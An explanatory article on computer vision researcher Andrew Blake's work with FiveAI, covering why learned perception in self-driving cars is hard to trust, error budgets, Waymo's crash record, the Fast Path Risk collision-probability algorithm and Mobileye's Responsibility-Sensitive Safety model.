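# Andrew Blake on self-driving cars and the safety of learned perception

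## Andrew Blake and his work with FiveAI

Andrew Blake is a British computer scientist who has worked since about 1980 on computer vision, the part of artificial intelligence that tries to make machines recognise what is in front of a camera. By 2018 he was also working with FiveAI (later Five), a British startup that set out to build driverless cars for city streets but ended up selling software for testing them. *FPR*, a technical paper from the company's Cambridge office (Blake, Bordallo and colleagues, 2018), starts from the premise that cameras and other sensors give only uncertain estimates of where things are, so nobody can certify that a path is free of collisions. But engineers can calculate how likely a collision is and pick paths for which the probability is low.

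Someone who tracks moving objects professionally would put it that way, and the idea is much older than Blake's interest in cars.

### Career in computer vision

Blake studied mathematics and electrical engineering at Cambridge, spent time at MIT, and then worked for Ferranti, an electronics firm in Edinburgh. In an oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled a project there with a military slant, which used a downward-facing camera on a helicopter to measure the helicopter's speed from how fast the ground moved past. The project folded, and he moved to the university to do a doctorate on vision. His programs then took an hour or more to process a single image, while a self-driving car has to interpret its surroundings several times a second.

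Blake spent 18 years as an academic, first in Edinburgh and then in Oxford. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Andrew Blake FREng FRS*, he is perhaps best known for the Condensation algorithm, a method for following complicated movement through a video. A simple tracker keeps one best guess of where the target is. If something in the background looks like the target, the guess jumps onto it and the tracker loses the target. Condensation keeps many guesses at once, each with a weight. For each new frame, it moves the guesses forward using a model of how the target tends to move, then gives more weight to those that fit the new image and discards most of those that fit badly. The output is a probability distribution over the target's possible positions, which can show that the target is probably in one place but might be in another.

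On his own page, *Professor Andrew Blake*, he calls this line of work visual tracking as probabilistic inference. It matters for driving because the software that uses the estimate can leave a cyclist more room when a distribution over possible positions shows that the estimate is poor. A single position doesn't show whether the error could be ten centimetres or two metres.

Blake joined Microsoft in 1999 to start a computer vision group in Cambridge because, he told the Edinburgh interviewer, he had decided the technology was finally ready for commercial use. He became director of the Cambridge laboratory in 2010. The group's best-known contribution to a product was the machine learning in Kinect, a camera for the Xbox games console that follows players' body movements. Blake and his colleagues won the Royal Academy of Engineering's MacRobert gold medal for this work in 2011. Kinect is an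 early mass-market example of learned perception, meaning software that finds and identifies objects in sensor data using rules learned from examples. Its errors had minor consequences, such as a player losing a point in a game.

From 2015 to 2018 he directed the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He stepped down in March 2018 to concentrate on research, and his biography at DataSig, a British data science research programme, names autonomous vehicles as his particular interest. The same year he set up Samsung's AI laboratory in Cambridge, and his post there lasted until 2022, according to the University of Cambridge's *Self-driving taxis coming to roads near you?* (2025).

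Most learned perception now runs on neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units whose settings a computer adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Blake did not see them coming. In the Edinburgh interview he said that most people, himself included, had sidelined Geoffrey Hinton, the researcher who did most to keep neural networks alive, for decades. To Blake the work had looked like a "crazy kind of obsession", and Hinton's intuitive way of thinking was hard going for the more mathematical people in the field. By April 2024 Blake had come round entirely. He called it "just unbelievable" that machines could answer questions on a broad range of topics and write essays, and he went so far as to say that AI had succeeded in explaining intelligence where neuroscience had failed. (Plenty of neuroscientists would dispute that.)

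So his doubts about driverless cars do not come from a low opinion of AI in general. He also admits that he misjudged the biggest technical question of his career, which is a reason for caution when he or anyone else predicts what learned perception will never be able to do.

### How a driving system works

FiveAI's chief executive and co-founder, Stan Boland, gave a compact description of a driving system in an opinion piece about the company's London trials. The software, wrote Boland (2020), in *What the UK's most advanced AV trials teach us about building public*, trust, takes the output of the sensors, builds a picture of the world, predicts what happens next, plans a motion and controls the vehicle. Engineers usually split this into five stages:

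- Sensing: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data.
- Perception: software turns the data into a list of objects, with a type, position and speed for each.
- Prediction: software estimates where each object on the list will be over the next few seconds.
- Planning: software chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of those predicted positions.
- Control: software converts the path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor.

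Everything after perception works from the list. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, about 13.4 metres per second, when a woman steps into its lane 25 metres ahead. On a dry road, hard braking (7 metres per second squared) stops the car in about 13 metres. If perception detects her at once, the car stops with about 12 metres to spare, ignoring small delays in the software and the brakes.

Now suppose perception misses her for one second because her dark coat blends into a shadow. Prediction has no pedestrian to predict, so planning treats the lane as empty and keeps the speed at 30 mph, which control holds precisely. By the time she appears on the list, the car has covered 13.4 of its 25 metres, and it hits her at about 9 mph. If the miss lasts a second and a half, it hits her at about 24 mph.

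Three of the five stages worked as designed, and the car still hit her. This kind of failure, in which perception does not detect an object that is there, is called a missed detection. Designers can partly guard against it. Radar can pick up what a camera misses, and the planner can slow the car near parked vans whether or not there is evidence of a person behind them, but the planner cannot steer around a particular pedestrian it has no information about.

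### FiveAI from 2015 to 2022

FiveAI dates its founding to September 2015 in its briefing for a 2018 conference panel (University of Leeds, *Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). Bosch, which later bought the company, gives 2016, but the earlier date is better because 2016 is when the first investment arrived. Boland founded FiveAI with five others, several of whom had worked with him at chip companies that Broadcom and Nvidia later bought.

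FiveAI raised its first funding, $2.7 million, in July 2016. In the launch announcement, Amadeus Capital Partners' *FiveAI announces $2.7m in equity funding to apply strong artificial intelligence* (2016), Boland said that computer vision could now be superior to human abilities and that FiveAI would build such a capability. The company also wanted the car to work out most of the scene as it drove, without the detailed 3D maps that other developers used. This saves a great deal of surveying, but the car has to rely more on perception because it has no detailed map to give it the positions of kerbs and buildings in advance.

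The goal in 2016 was "Level 5". SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready, provided the car stays inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. Level 5 removes that limit. News reports tend to omit the limit when they describe Level 4. For example, Automotive News Europe's *Bosch acquires UK self-driving startup Five* (2022) describes Level 4 as the point at which the vehicle can take full control. Level 4 is achievable only because of the limit, which lets a developer start with one suburb in dry weather and leave other places and conditions for later.

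By September 2017 FiveAI was aiming for Level 4. According to BusinessCloud's *Driverless tech firm FiveAI attracts £26.8m funding* (2017), the company raised another £14 million from investors, on top of £12.8 million from the government for StreetWise, a project it led with partners including the insurer Direct Line and the University of Oxford. It planned a shared driverless service for Londoners who still drove part or all of their commute. A year later the company had 123 staff, about 40% of them with doctorates, at six sites. The StreetWise cars carried passengers around south London in late 2019, with safety drivers at the wheel.

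In March 2020, the company announced a further $41 million, for a total of $77 million, and dropped its plan to run its own fleet. Boland told Lewin (2020), in *Self-driving cars*, that perhaps a dozen companies worldwide would integrate whole driving systems, and that Five would probably not be among them. It would license software to larger companies instead. He attributed much of this change to what the team had learned on the road. Shadows, reflections and hidden objects could all cause the software to make mistakes, and it had to handle a very large number of uncommon situations. That September, Boland described a "chasm" between a prototype like StreetWise and a system that works reliably all the time.

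This retreat is some evidence that perception is difficult, but not clean evidence. Lewin notes that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, had announced a $2.25 billion funding round the day before. A firm with $77 million had good reason to stop competing directly even if its perception software had been excellent. Selling to other companies was not a new idea either, since in 2016 FiveAI had expected to supply its software to carmakers and transport operators. In 2020 it dropped the plan to provide a complete self-driving system.

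Much of what Five now offered was help with validation and verification, which people often confuse. Validation means checking that a system's specification is complete and accurate, while verification means gaining confidence that the system meets it. If the specification requires the software to detect anyone standing or walking within 60 metres, engineers can verify this by running the software on thousands of recorded scenes and counting the misses. Good validation would reveal that the specification omits people in wheelchairs and a man crouching in the road to pick up his keys. Software that passes verification can still run that man over. Certification is a legal act in which an authority recognises that a product meets the requirements. A company like Five can help produce the evidence, but it cannot certify a car.

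Bosch, the German car parts and technology group, announced on 12 April 2022 that it was buying Five for an undisclosed sum. The two companies had signed the deal at the beginning of the month, according to the Associated Press' *Germany's Bosch buys British automated driving startup Five* (2022). It still needed approval from competition authorities, which Hope (2022), in *Bosch Acquires Self-Driving Company Five AI*, expected to take about two months. Five had about 140 staff by then, and its main product was a cloud platform that let engineers analyse data from test vehicles and run driving software through simulated scenarios.

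The company has continued under Bosch. An undated notice, AutoTechInsight's *Five AI secures UK funding to develop autonomous-vehicle testing software*, describes a government-funded simulation tool for Level 3 and "Level 2++", an industry label for advanced driver assistance that a human still has to supervise. Those levels are well below the Level 5 that the company was aiming for in 2016, though this one tool may not reflect everything Five does.

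### Blake's role in the company

Blake was a "consultant and Scientific Adviser" to FiveAI, according to both a biography from his former employer, Microsoft (*Andrew Blake*), and the notice for his talk *Quantifying the risk of collision for self driving cars* at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. When Five announced its change of direction in March 2020, it named him as one of four scientific advisers, alongside Philip Torr of Oxford, Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College and John McDermid of York (Amadeus Capital Partners, *Five raises $41m in Series B funding to tackle the biggest challenges*, 2020).

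Torr had the more senior title. The Org's *Philip Torr*, a profile on a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists him as FiveAI's chief scientific adviser. He also holds an Oxford research chair named after the company, and TRL's *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles* confirms that his research group was a member of the StreetWise consortium.

It is unclear when Blake's role at FiveAI began or ended. The earliest firm date is April 2018, when the collision-risk paper came out, a month after he left the Turing Institute. He was its first and corresponding author and gave FiveAI's Cambridge address and a company email account, so his role included technical work. He may have started earlier. In September 2017, City A.M.'s *UK artificial intelligence startup FiveAI lands £14m series B from Lakestar Capital* mentioned advisers from the Alan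 Turing Institute, which Blake was then running, but named nobody. The Microsoft biography and the talk notice are undated, but both list him as chairing Samsung's laboratory, which opened in 2018, and advising Siemens, which he stopped doing in 2019, so they probably date from one of those two years.

The last dated mention of Blake's connection with FiveAI is the March 2020 announcement. Bosch did not mention him when it bought the company two years later. On his own page, he writes that he has established or advises startups in several fields, including self-driving, but he does not name them.

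Blake's work with FiveAI did not make him a founder or an executive of the company, or put him in charge of its road tests. Boland made most of the company's claims about its cars and their safety. The sources for Blake's own views are the 2018 paper, which bears his name, and his lectures and talks.

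## Why learned perception is hard to trust, and how rare its errors must be

In a public lecture at Cambridge on 1 March 2019, which later became the book chapter *Computer Vision* (2021), Blake asked whether we can trust the judgement of machines that see. He was asking about more than cars, since similar software was starting to diagnose disease from scans and guide surgical robots. He was worried because people cannot easily interpret the signals inside a neural network, and because small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can often reverse the network's decision.

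Neither of the lecture's two reasons shows how often a car will go wrong. Blake added figures for that in 2025, and FiveAI had made its own calculation in 2020. The figures make a stronger case than the two reasons, though they also rely on a weak step.

### Opaque signals and reversible decisions

A camera image reaches a neural network as a grid of brightness values, often more than a million of them. The first layer multiplies these values by weights set during training, adds the results in small groups and sends the sums to the next layer, which does the same. After many layers, the network produces a few scores, such as 0.97 for "pedestrian". An engineer can print out every number, but a value of 3.2 in the twentieth layer usually doesn't correspond to anything people have a word for, so nobody can check it as they would check a line in a braking calculation.

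Blake concluded that this makes the decisions harder to understand "and therefore trust". Trust may not depend on understanding, though. People trust other drivers without knowing how their brains work, because most drivers have a decent record. But engineers can't find faults in an opaque network by reading through its working. They have to count its errors instead, which takes a very long time if the errors must be very rare.

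A toy detector with a single layer shows how a tiny change to an image can reverse a decision. It multiplies each of a million brightness values by a weight of plus or minus 0.0002 and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. For one image the total is +100. Somebody who knows the weights darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by one step out of 255 and brightens the others by one step. Each change lowers the total by 0.0002, so a million of them lower it by 200, to −100. The detector no longer reports the pedestrian, although no human would notice any difference in the picture. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by only 0.2.

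Real networks are more complicated but often have the same weakness. Researchers call these doctored images adversarial examples, and Blake said they suggest "a certain fragility".

Such attacks are limited evidence about road safety. An attacker needs to know something about the network and have a way to alter what the camera receives, and few road accidents will start like that. Errors in ordinary scenes matter more. The University of York's guidance on the safety of machine learning describes a network that might score an object as 83% pedestrian in one video frame and as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign in the next, with no visible difference between the two. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a car could meet this kind of error without any attacker. To judge the danger, we need to know how often it happens.

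### The accuracy figures in Blake's Macau talk

Blake discussed rates in a video talk to a forum at the University of Macau on 31 March 2025, in which he also urged companies to disclose more safety data. The only account of what he said is Macao News' *Data transparency needed to foster support for self-driving cars* (2025), which was updated on 3 April and dates the talk to "Monday morning". The programme, University of Macau's *The 1st Clare Hall, University of Cambridge* (2025), lists Blake in a session starting at 11:15 on 31 March, and an official notice confirms that the forum went ahead (Macao SAR Government's *UM, Cambridge co-host first forum on sustainable development and renew cooperation agreement* (2025)).

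Blake started with Netflix, which he said gets 90% of its recommendations right. That is not impressive, but "no one dies for choosing the wrong movie". Face recognition gets about 99.9% right, but that still means one error per thousand decisions, and these systems make millions.

Macao News printed three contradictory figures for the accuracy that the technology ideally needs. An accuracy of 99.9999999% means one error in a billion. "Seven 9's" would normally mean 99.99999%, or one error in ten million. The same sentence also gives "a single mistake for every hundred million decisions", which is eight nines. The strictest figure allows a hundredth as many errors as the loosest, and the article doesn't make clear which one Blake gave.

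### FiveAI's error budget

FiveAI's calculation appears on a 2020 slide called "A Hierarchy of Errors". Subramanian Ramamoorthy, an Edinburgh roboticist, was still teaching from the slide in *Autonomous Vehicles – A Case Study* (2026). He had advised FiveAI and co-written the collision-risk paper with Blake. The slide carries the company's copyright and names no author, so it is safest to attribute the calculation to FiveAI rather than to Blake.

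FiveAI assumed an average speed of 20 mph and one decision every two seconds, which is 1,800 decisions an hour, or 90 a mile. For human drivers, the slide gives 1.5 × 10⁵ for collisions, 10⁶ for injuries and 10⁸ for deaths. If these are miles, people have one collision per 150,000 miles, or per 13.5 million decisions. A machine whose every error caused a collision could therefore make about 7 errors in 100 million decisions and match the human collision rate. FiveAI rounded this to 10⁻⁷ errors per decision.

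The other end of the scale is 10⁻³, or one error per thousand decisions, which seems to be where FiveAI placed the best perception software of 2020. At that rate an error occurs every 11 miles, or about every half hour at 20 mph. Errors would have to become about 13,500 times rarer to meet the budget.

Ramamoorthy's published text gives no units for the slide's three numbers, so the reading in miles needs checking. Hours don't fit, because 150,000 hours between collisions would allow about 4 errors in a billion, far below the slide's 10⁻⁷. Kilometres would fit about as well as miles, but FiveAI gave the speed in miles per hour, and using kilometres would change the answer by a factor of only 1.6.

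British accident figures are a better test. FiveAI published some in a white paper on certification with thirteen named contributors, including Blake. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, counted one motor insurance claim per 75,000 miles driven in 2016, one accident reported to the police per 2.4 million miles, and one reported serious injury per 12.6 million. The slide's 150,000 miles is the right order of magnitude for a claim, but it is twice the British average. It happens to be what you get by halving the claims rate, and Koopman and colleagues thought that halving the collision rate was the least the public would accept. (They put the result at one incident per 200,000 miles, which is a generous rounding.)

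At 90 decisions a mile, the accuracy figures from Macau translate into distances:

| Accuracy | Errors per decision | Average distance between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 180 metres |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 miles |
| 99.99999% | 1 in 10 million | 110,000 miles |
| 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million | 1.1 million miles |
| 99.9999999% | 1 in a billion | 11 million miles |

So each of the three contradictory figures is defensible, depending on which accident rate the machine has to match. One error in ten million is a little lower than the British rate of insurance claims, and one in a billion is close to the rate of reported serious injuries.

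The number of decisions an hour is just as much a choice. Lala (2022) separately set a budget for missed detections of people of 5.5 in 100 million in good conditions, which is close to FiveAI's 7 only because two differences in their assumptions happen to cancel out. Lala was trying to match the human rate of deaths, which are far rarer than collisions, but assumed only ten safety-critical decisions an hour against FiveAI's 1,800. With 1,800 decisions an hour, Lala's budget would shrink to about 3 errors in 10 billion.

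The agreement about the error rates machine learning already achieves is more informative. Lala wrote that a missed-detection rate between 0.1% and 0.01% counts as excellent for most machine learning, which is near FiveAI's figure for 2020 and Blake's for face recognition. If an error means a crash, these rates would have to fall enormously to meet any of these budgets.

### From an error to a collision

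A single perception error usually doesn't cause a collision. If a car doing 20 mph has a clear view of a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and perception misses her for one two-second decision, the car covers 18 metres in that time. That leaves 42 metres, and the car needs about 6 to stop. Perception could miss her three times in a row and the car would still barely stop in time. Other errors matter even less, such as missing a van parked on the far side of the road. False alarms mostly cause unnecessary braking, which is unpleasant for passengers and occasionally dangerous if another car is following too closely.

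We can put this into the budget. Let *p* be the errors per decision and *c* the share of errors that end in a collision. Then

collisions per mile = 90 × *p* × *c*

and one collision per 150,000 miles requires *p* × *c* to be about 7 in 100 million. FiveAI's budget is the special case in which *c* is 1. A car with the perception of 2020, at one error per thousand decisions, would also meet the target if only one error in 13,500 led to a collision. (In practice it would need to do somewhat better, because bad planning and other people's driving cause collisions too.)

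FiveAI knew this, and its slide lists ways to close the gap. One is to choose movements that allow for imperfect perception. Two others aim to reduce the errors themselves, by combining several frames over time and by combining different kinds of sensor.

In theory, combining sensors greatly reduces the number of missed objects. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one object in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one object in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

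Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that defeats both at once, such as heavy spray from a lorry. Those shared misses come to 50 per million objects (0.05 × 1/1,000), and the independent ones add 0.9. The pair therefore misses about fifty times as many objects as it would if all misses were independent. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would remove nearly all of the 0.9 but none of the 50. The 5% is invented, but with most other values, shared causes would still account for almost all of the remaining misses once there are two or three decent sensors.

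There is good reason to expect errors in learned perception to share causes. Strigini (2021) accepted the assumption of independence for random hardware faults, which good design can make rare enough. He worried more about software bugs and imperfect machine learning, because these cause failures with high probability in specific situations. A detector might miss one pedestrian in a thousand at random, in which case it will probably detect the person in the next frame. Or it might miss only people carrying large sheets of plywood, who make up one pedestrian in a thousand, and miss them every time. It will then also miss the person in the next frame and the twenty after it.

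Koopman and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model to describe the same problem. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and a collision happens when the holes line up. They add that replacing a human driver replaces the slices, so errors of detection and prediction take the place of inattention and blind spots. Nobody can work out from the old slices how often the new holes will line up, so *c* has to be measured, and crash records are the best measurements available.

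### The crash record of driverless taxis

In the University of Cambridge notice for a talk on 24 January 2025, Blake pointed out that several substantial companies had given up on self-driving after investing billions of dollars, leaving Google with limited services in California and Arizona and Baidu operating in China. He wrote that these withdrawals were perhaps not surprising "because AI has no track record in safety critical systems".

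That claim was already too strong for driving. By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has since compared those miles with human driving in the same four cities and years. Companies must report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the incident descriptions and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers.

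The judgement calls in that method leave some room for error, and the total is based on only 64 driverless crashes. The results also varied by city, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

The newest figures are Waymo's own and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table's first row gives the absolute rates from the IIHS study as Smart Cities Dive reported them, and the other rows are Waymo's.

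| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable, 2021–24 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Any reported injury, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle, to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Waymo compares its cars with everyone driving a passenger vehicle in the same counties on the same types of road, including drunk and exhausted drivers. It gives extra weight to the districts where it drives most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be harder to beat, but nobody has good mileage data for them.

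In FiveAI's terms, 1.28 crashes per million miles is one crash per 70 million decisions, about five times better than the budget. This comparison is too favorable to Waymo, because a bump that nobody would report to the police can still lead to an insurance claim. Only 22% of the incidents in the IIHS sample, which covered several companies, were serious enough to count. If the same share holds for Waymo's driverless cars, they had a reportable incident of some kind about every 170,000 miles, which is still slightly better than the slide's 150,000.

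So at least one driverless system, Waymo's, does roughly what FiveAI's budget demanded. Its perception may still make more than 7 errors in 100 million decisions, because the crash rate depends on *p* × *c*, and Waymo's crash data don't reveal either factor separately. That perception may be extraordinarily accurate, or the rest of the system may cope with plenty of errors. Blake's 99.9% is therefore not enough to conclude that driverless cars can't yet match human drivers, since Waymo's can.

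The record has limits, though. It covers surface streets but not freeways, none of the cities gets much snow, and the data pool many versions of the software. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. At the slide's human rate of one death per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three over that distance. The record also covers only Waymo. Its competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

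A less obvious problem is that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) found from state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has no one inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. But this can't explain much of the gap, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%.

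Individual cases are harder to interpret. In January 2026 a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. In August a man died in Dallas after another car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A comparison that ignores fault would count that as a fatal crash involving a Waymo, although a perception error may not have contributed to it.

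Crash rates also leave out errors that happen to do no harm. Waymo's cars in Austin have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, and the NTSB, the US accident investigator, is looking into it. On 12 January 2026 one of the cars stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. That mistake was at least partly human, so Waymo's record reflects its remote workers as well as its software. Six vehicles passed the bus, at least one of them an ordinary passenger car. None of them hit anyone, so the incident doesn't count towards any crash rate.

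## Calculating collision risk when perception is uncertain

A self-driving car's planner has to choose a path in a fraction of a second, using whatever list of objects perception has just produced. FiveAI's Fast Path Risk (FPR) method estimates the collision risk of a path when the positions on that list may be wrong. Blake, Bordallo and colleagues described the first version in *Efficient Computation of Collision Probabilities for Safe Motion Planning* (2018). The journal version, *FPR-Fast Path Risk Algorithm to Evaluate Collision Probability* (2020), added a seventh author. Both papers list their authors alphabetically, so Blake's position as first author doesn't indicate how much of the work he did.

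Nobody can certify that a path is free of collisions, so someone sets a maximum collision risk. The planner discards every candidate path that exceeds it, however smooth the ride, and then chooses among the rest for comfort or travel time.

### From an uncertain position to a collision risk

FPR builds on a model by the roboticist Christian Laugier and his collaborators. The position of each obstacle's centre is represented by a probability distribution, which is highest at the best estimate. Each path has a swept area, the ground the car would pass over. A van whose centre is outside the swept area can still have a corner in it, so the method enlarges the area by the van's shape. The car hits the van if the van's centre lies anywhere in the enlarged area, so the probability of a collision is the share of the van's distribution that falls within that area.

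Suppose a car drives straight past a parked van with an estimated gap of one metre, so that only sideways errors matter. If the errors follow a bell curve, the risk depends on their standard deviation, which measures their typical size. Blake and his co-authors used the three standard deviations below in their tests.

| Standard deviation of position error | Risk with a gap of 1 metre | Gap needed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 |
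|---|---|---|
| 0.2 metres | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.85 metres |
| 0.3 metres | 1 in 2,300 | 1.3 metres |
| 0.7 metres | 1 in 13 | 3.0 metres |

Few city streets have three metres to spare beside a parked van, so a low threshold is only practical if perception is accurate.

Some older methods divide the road into cells and give each cell its own probability of being occupied. They can overestimate the risk if they then treat the cells as independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a lorry sticks out into the path, where it would cover ten cells. The risk of collision is 1%, but treating the cells as ten independent risks of 1% gives 9.6%. FPR avoids this error because it assigns the uncertainty to the lorry rather than to each cell.

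With several obstacles, the exact risk of hitting at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…

provided the position errors are independent. FPR simply adds the separate risks, and the sum can never be lower than the exact figure. For risks of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0005, the sum is 0.0125 and the exact total is 0.01247. The two drift apart when the risks are large (three obstacles at 0.5 each give 1.5 instead of 0.875), but no sane planner would consider such a path anyway.

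### The convolution trick

The exact calculation must enlarge the swept area separately for each obstacle and repeat this for each path, so 32 paths and 15 obstacles require 480 calculations. FPR replaces them with two grids of the ground, which the software fills in once per scene and reuses for every path.

For the first grid, the software takes the outline of each obstacle and smears it over all the positions the obstacle might have, in proportion to their probability. Mathematicians call this kind of smearing a convolution. The software adds up the results for all the obstacles and halves them. The second grid does the same with each obstacle's solid area, scaled so that every obstacle counts as 1 in total. The risk bound for a path is then

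*F* = ∫ ∂*A*(x) *G*₁(x) dx + ∫ *A*(x) *G*₂(x) dx

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two grids, ∂*A* picks out the edge of the swept area and *A* its interior. In words, the software adds up the first grid along the edge of the path and the second grid over the inside.

This gives a bound because any overlap between an obstacle and the swept area counts for at least 1. An obstacle wholly inside the swept area counts as exactly 1 in the second grid. If an obstacle straddles the edge, the two outlines must cross at least twice, and each crossing counts for at least a half. An overlap often counts for more than 1. For example, outlines that cross at 30 degrees count double, and the second grid adds something for the part of the obstacle that is inside.

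For *N* paths and *K* obstacles, the work now grows with *N* + *K* instead of *N* × *K*, which means 47 steps instead of 480 in the example. The steps don't all take the same amount of computation, so the actual saving has to be measured.

### What the tests measured

Blake and colleagues ran that test on KITTI, a public collection of recorded traffic scenes. They used 7,481 bird's-eye views, treated the vehicles in them as rectangles and generated 240,498 paths, about 32 per scene. They took the vehicles' positions from human labels and simulated position errors with a standard deviation of 0.7 metres.

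FPR was on average more than three times as fast as the exact calculation for the first path in a scene, and about a hundred times as fast for later paths, which took 10 milliseconds each. At that rate, 32 paths take about a third of a second. That is usable, though not by a huge margin, since a car doing 30 mph covers a little over four metres in that time.

The bound averaged 2.72 times the exact risk, and for 93% of the paths the ratio was between 1 and 10. Overestimating the risk errs on the safe side. If the ratio is 3 and the threshold is one in a thousand, a path that only just passes has a true risk of one in three thousand.

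These results show that the calculation is fast and the bound is reasonably tight. They are not evidence of how well FPR would prevent crashes, because the bound and the "exact" risk were both calculated from the same invented errors, rather than from the errors of real perception software.

### What a low rating leaves out

A limit on the collision risk of a single path is not enough to determine a car's crash rate. FiveAI's error budget assumed 90 decisions a mile. If each carried the full risk allowed by a threshold of one in 100,000, the car would hit something about every 1,100 miles, far short of FiveAI's target of 150,000. Collisions would be less frequent in real driving, since most paths carry far less risk than the threshold allows and the car can measure again and replan before it reaches the obstacle. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) notes that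 even in basic cases the probability of a collision has more than one interpretation.

The bound also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. The paper assumes that position errors are independent, but adding up the risks gives a valid upper limit even if the errors are linked. Errors in the distributions matter much more. Suppose perception gives a standard deviation of 0.3 metres when the true figure is 0.7. A path that passes a van with a gap of 1.3 metres is then given a risk of one in 100,000 when the real risk is about one in 30. The shapes also have to be right, and the calculation would be wrong if the van's shape left out a ladder sticking out of the back.

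The biggest omission is missed detections. FPR needs a distribution for each obstacle, and an obstacle that perception misses doesn't have one, so it adds nothing to the bound. Blake and colleagues acknowledged that a complete system would have to account for missed detections, and put the risk of a miss at about one in a thousand.

To see the effect, suppose that one in ten of the paths a planner considers has a person standing in it. (The one in ten is invented.) If perception misses one person in a thousand and keeps missing her, then

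true risk ≈ 1/100,000 + 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 11/100,000

which is eleven times the rating. A stricter threshold barely helps. Lowering it to one in ten million removes nearly all of the first term and none of the second, so the risk is still about one in 10,000. If only one miss in twenty lasts long enough to matter, the true risk is one and a half times the rating, which is much less alarming. The answer depends on how long misses last, and FPR has no way to calculate that.

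### When no path is acceptable

An over-cautious bound can make the planner reject an acceptable path. Suppose the only way past a row of vans has a true risk of 5 in a million, within a threshold of 10 in a million. At the average ratio of 2.72, FPR puts the risk at nearly 14 in a million, so the planner rejects the path and the car stops in a live lane, where it is a hazard as well as a nuisance. Roboticists call a machine in this state a "frozen robot".

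FPR's estimates are also cautious because it compares areas of ground and ignores when anything occupies them. This matters little for parked cars or over very short intervals. But a cyclist crossing the road 30 metres ahead will be gone before the car arrives, and a map without times can't show that. Blake and his co-authors left moving obstacles to future work. Later papers have taken up the problem. *Fast Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Learned Models of Agent Futures*, for example, calculates collision risks from a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go.

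*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) attributes aborted manoeuvres and slower lap times elsewhere in robotics to excess caution. To reduce this caution, it uses the vehicle's true rectangular shape instead of the circle that simpler methods draw around it, and adds up the risk over time.

### Mobileye's rules for blame-free driving

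Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes camera systems for cars, wanted a stronger guarantee than a low probability of collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which aims to guarantee that the car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car avoids every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars beside it swerve into it.

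The model turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is poor, into formulas. For a car that follows another, the safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*𝒻² / 2*B*

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula takes the worst case: the front car brakes at its maximum, *B*, while the rear car goes on accelerating at *a* until it responds, and then brakes at only *b*. With both cars at 30 mph, a response time of half a second and plausible values for the rest (2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*), the gap is about 22 metres.

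In the proof, the rear car must respond as assumed in the formula as soon as the gap becomes too small, and it then either restores the gap or stops without a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since confirmed the result for motion along the lane with a computer-checked proof. But the guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*, and if *B* is set very high, the rear car has to treat everything in front of it as already stationary. Mobileye wanted regulators to pick the values.

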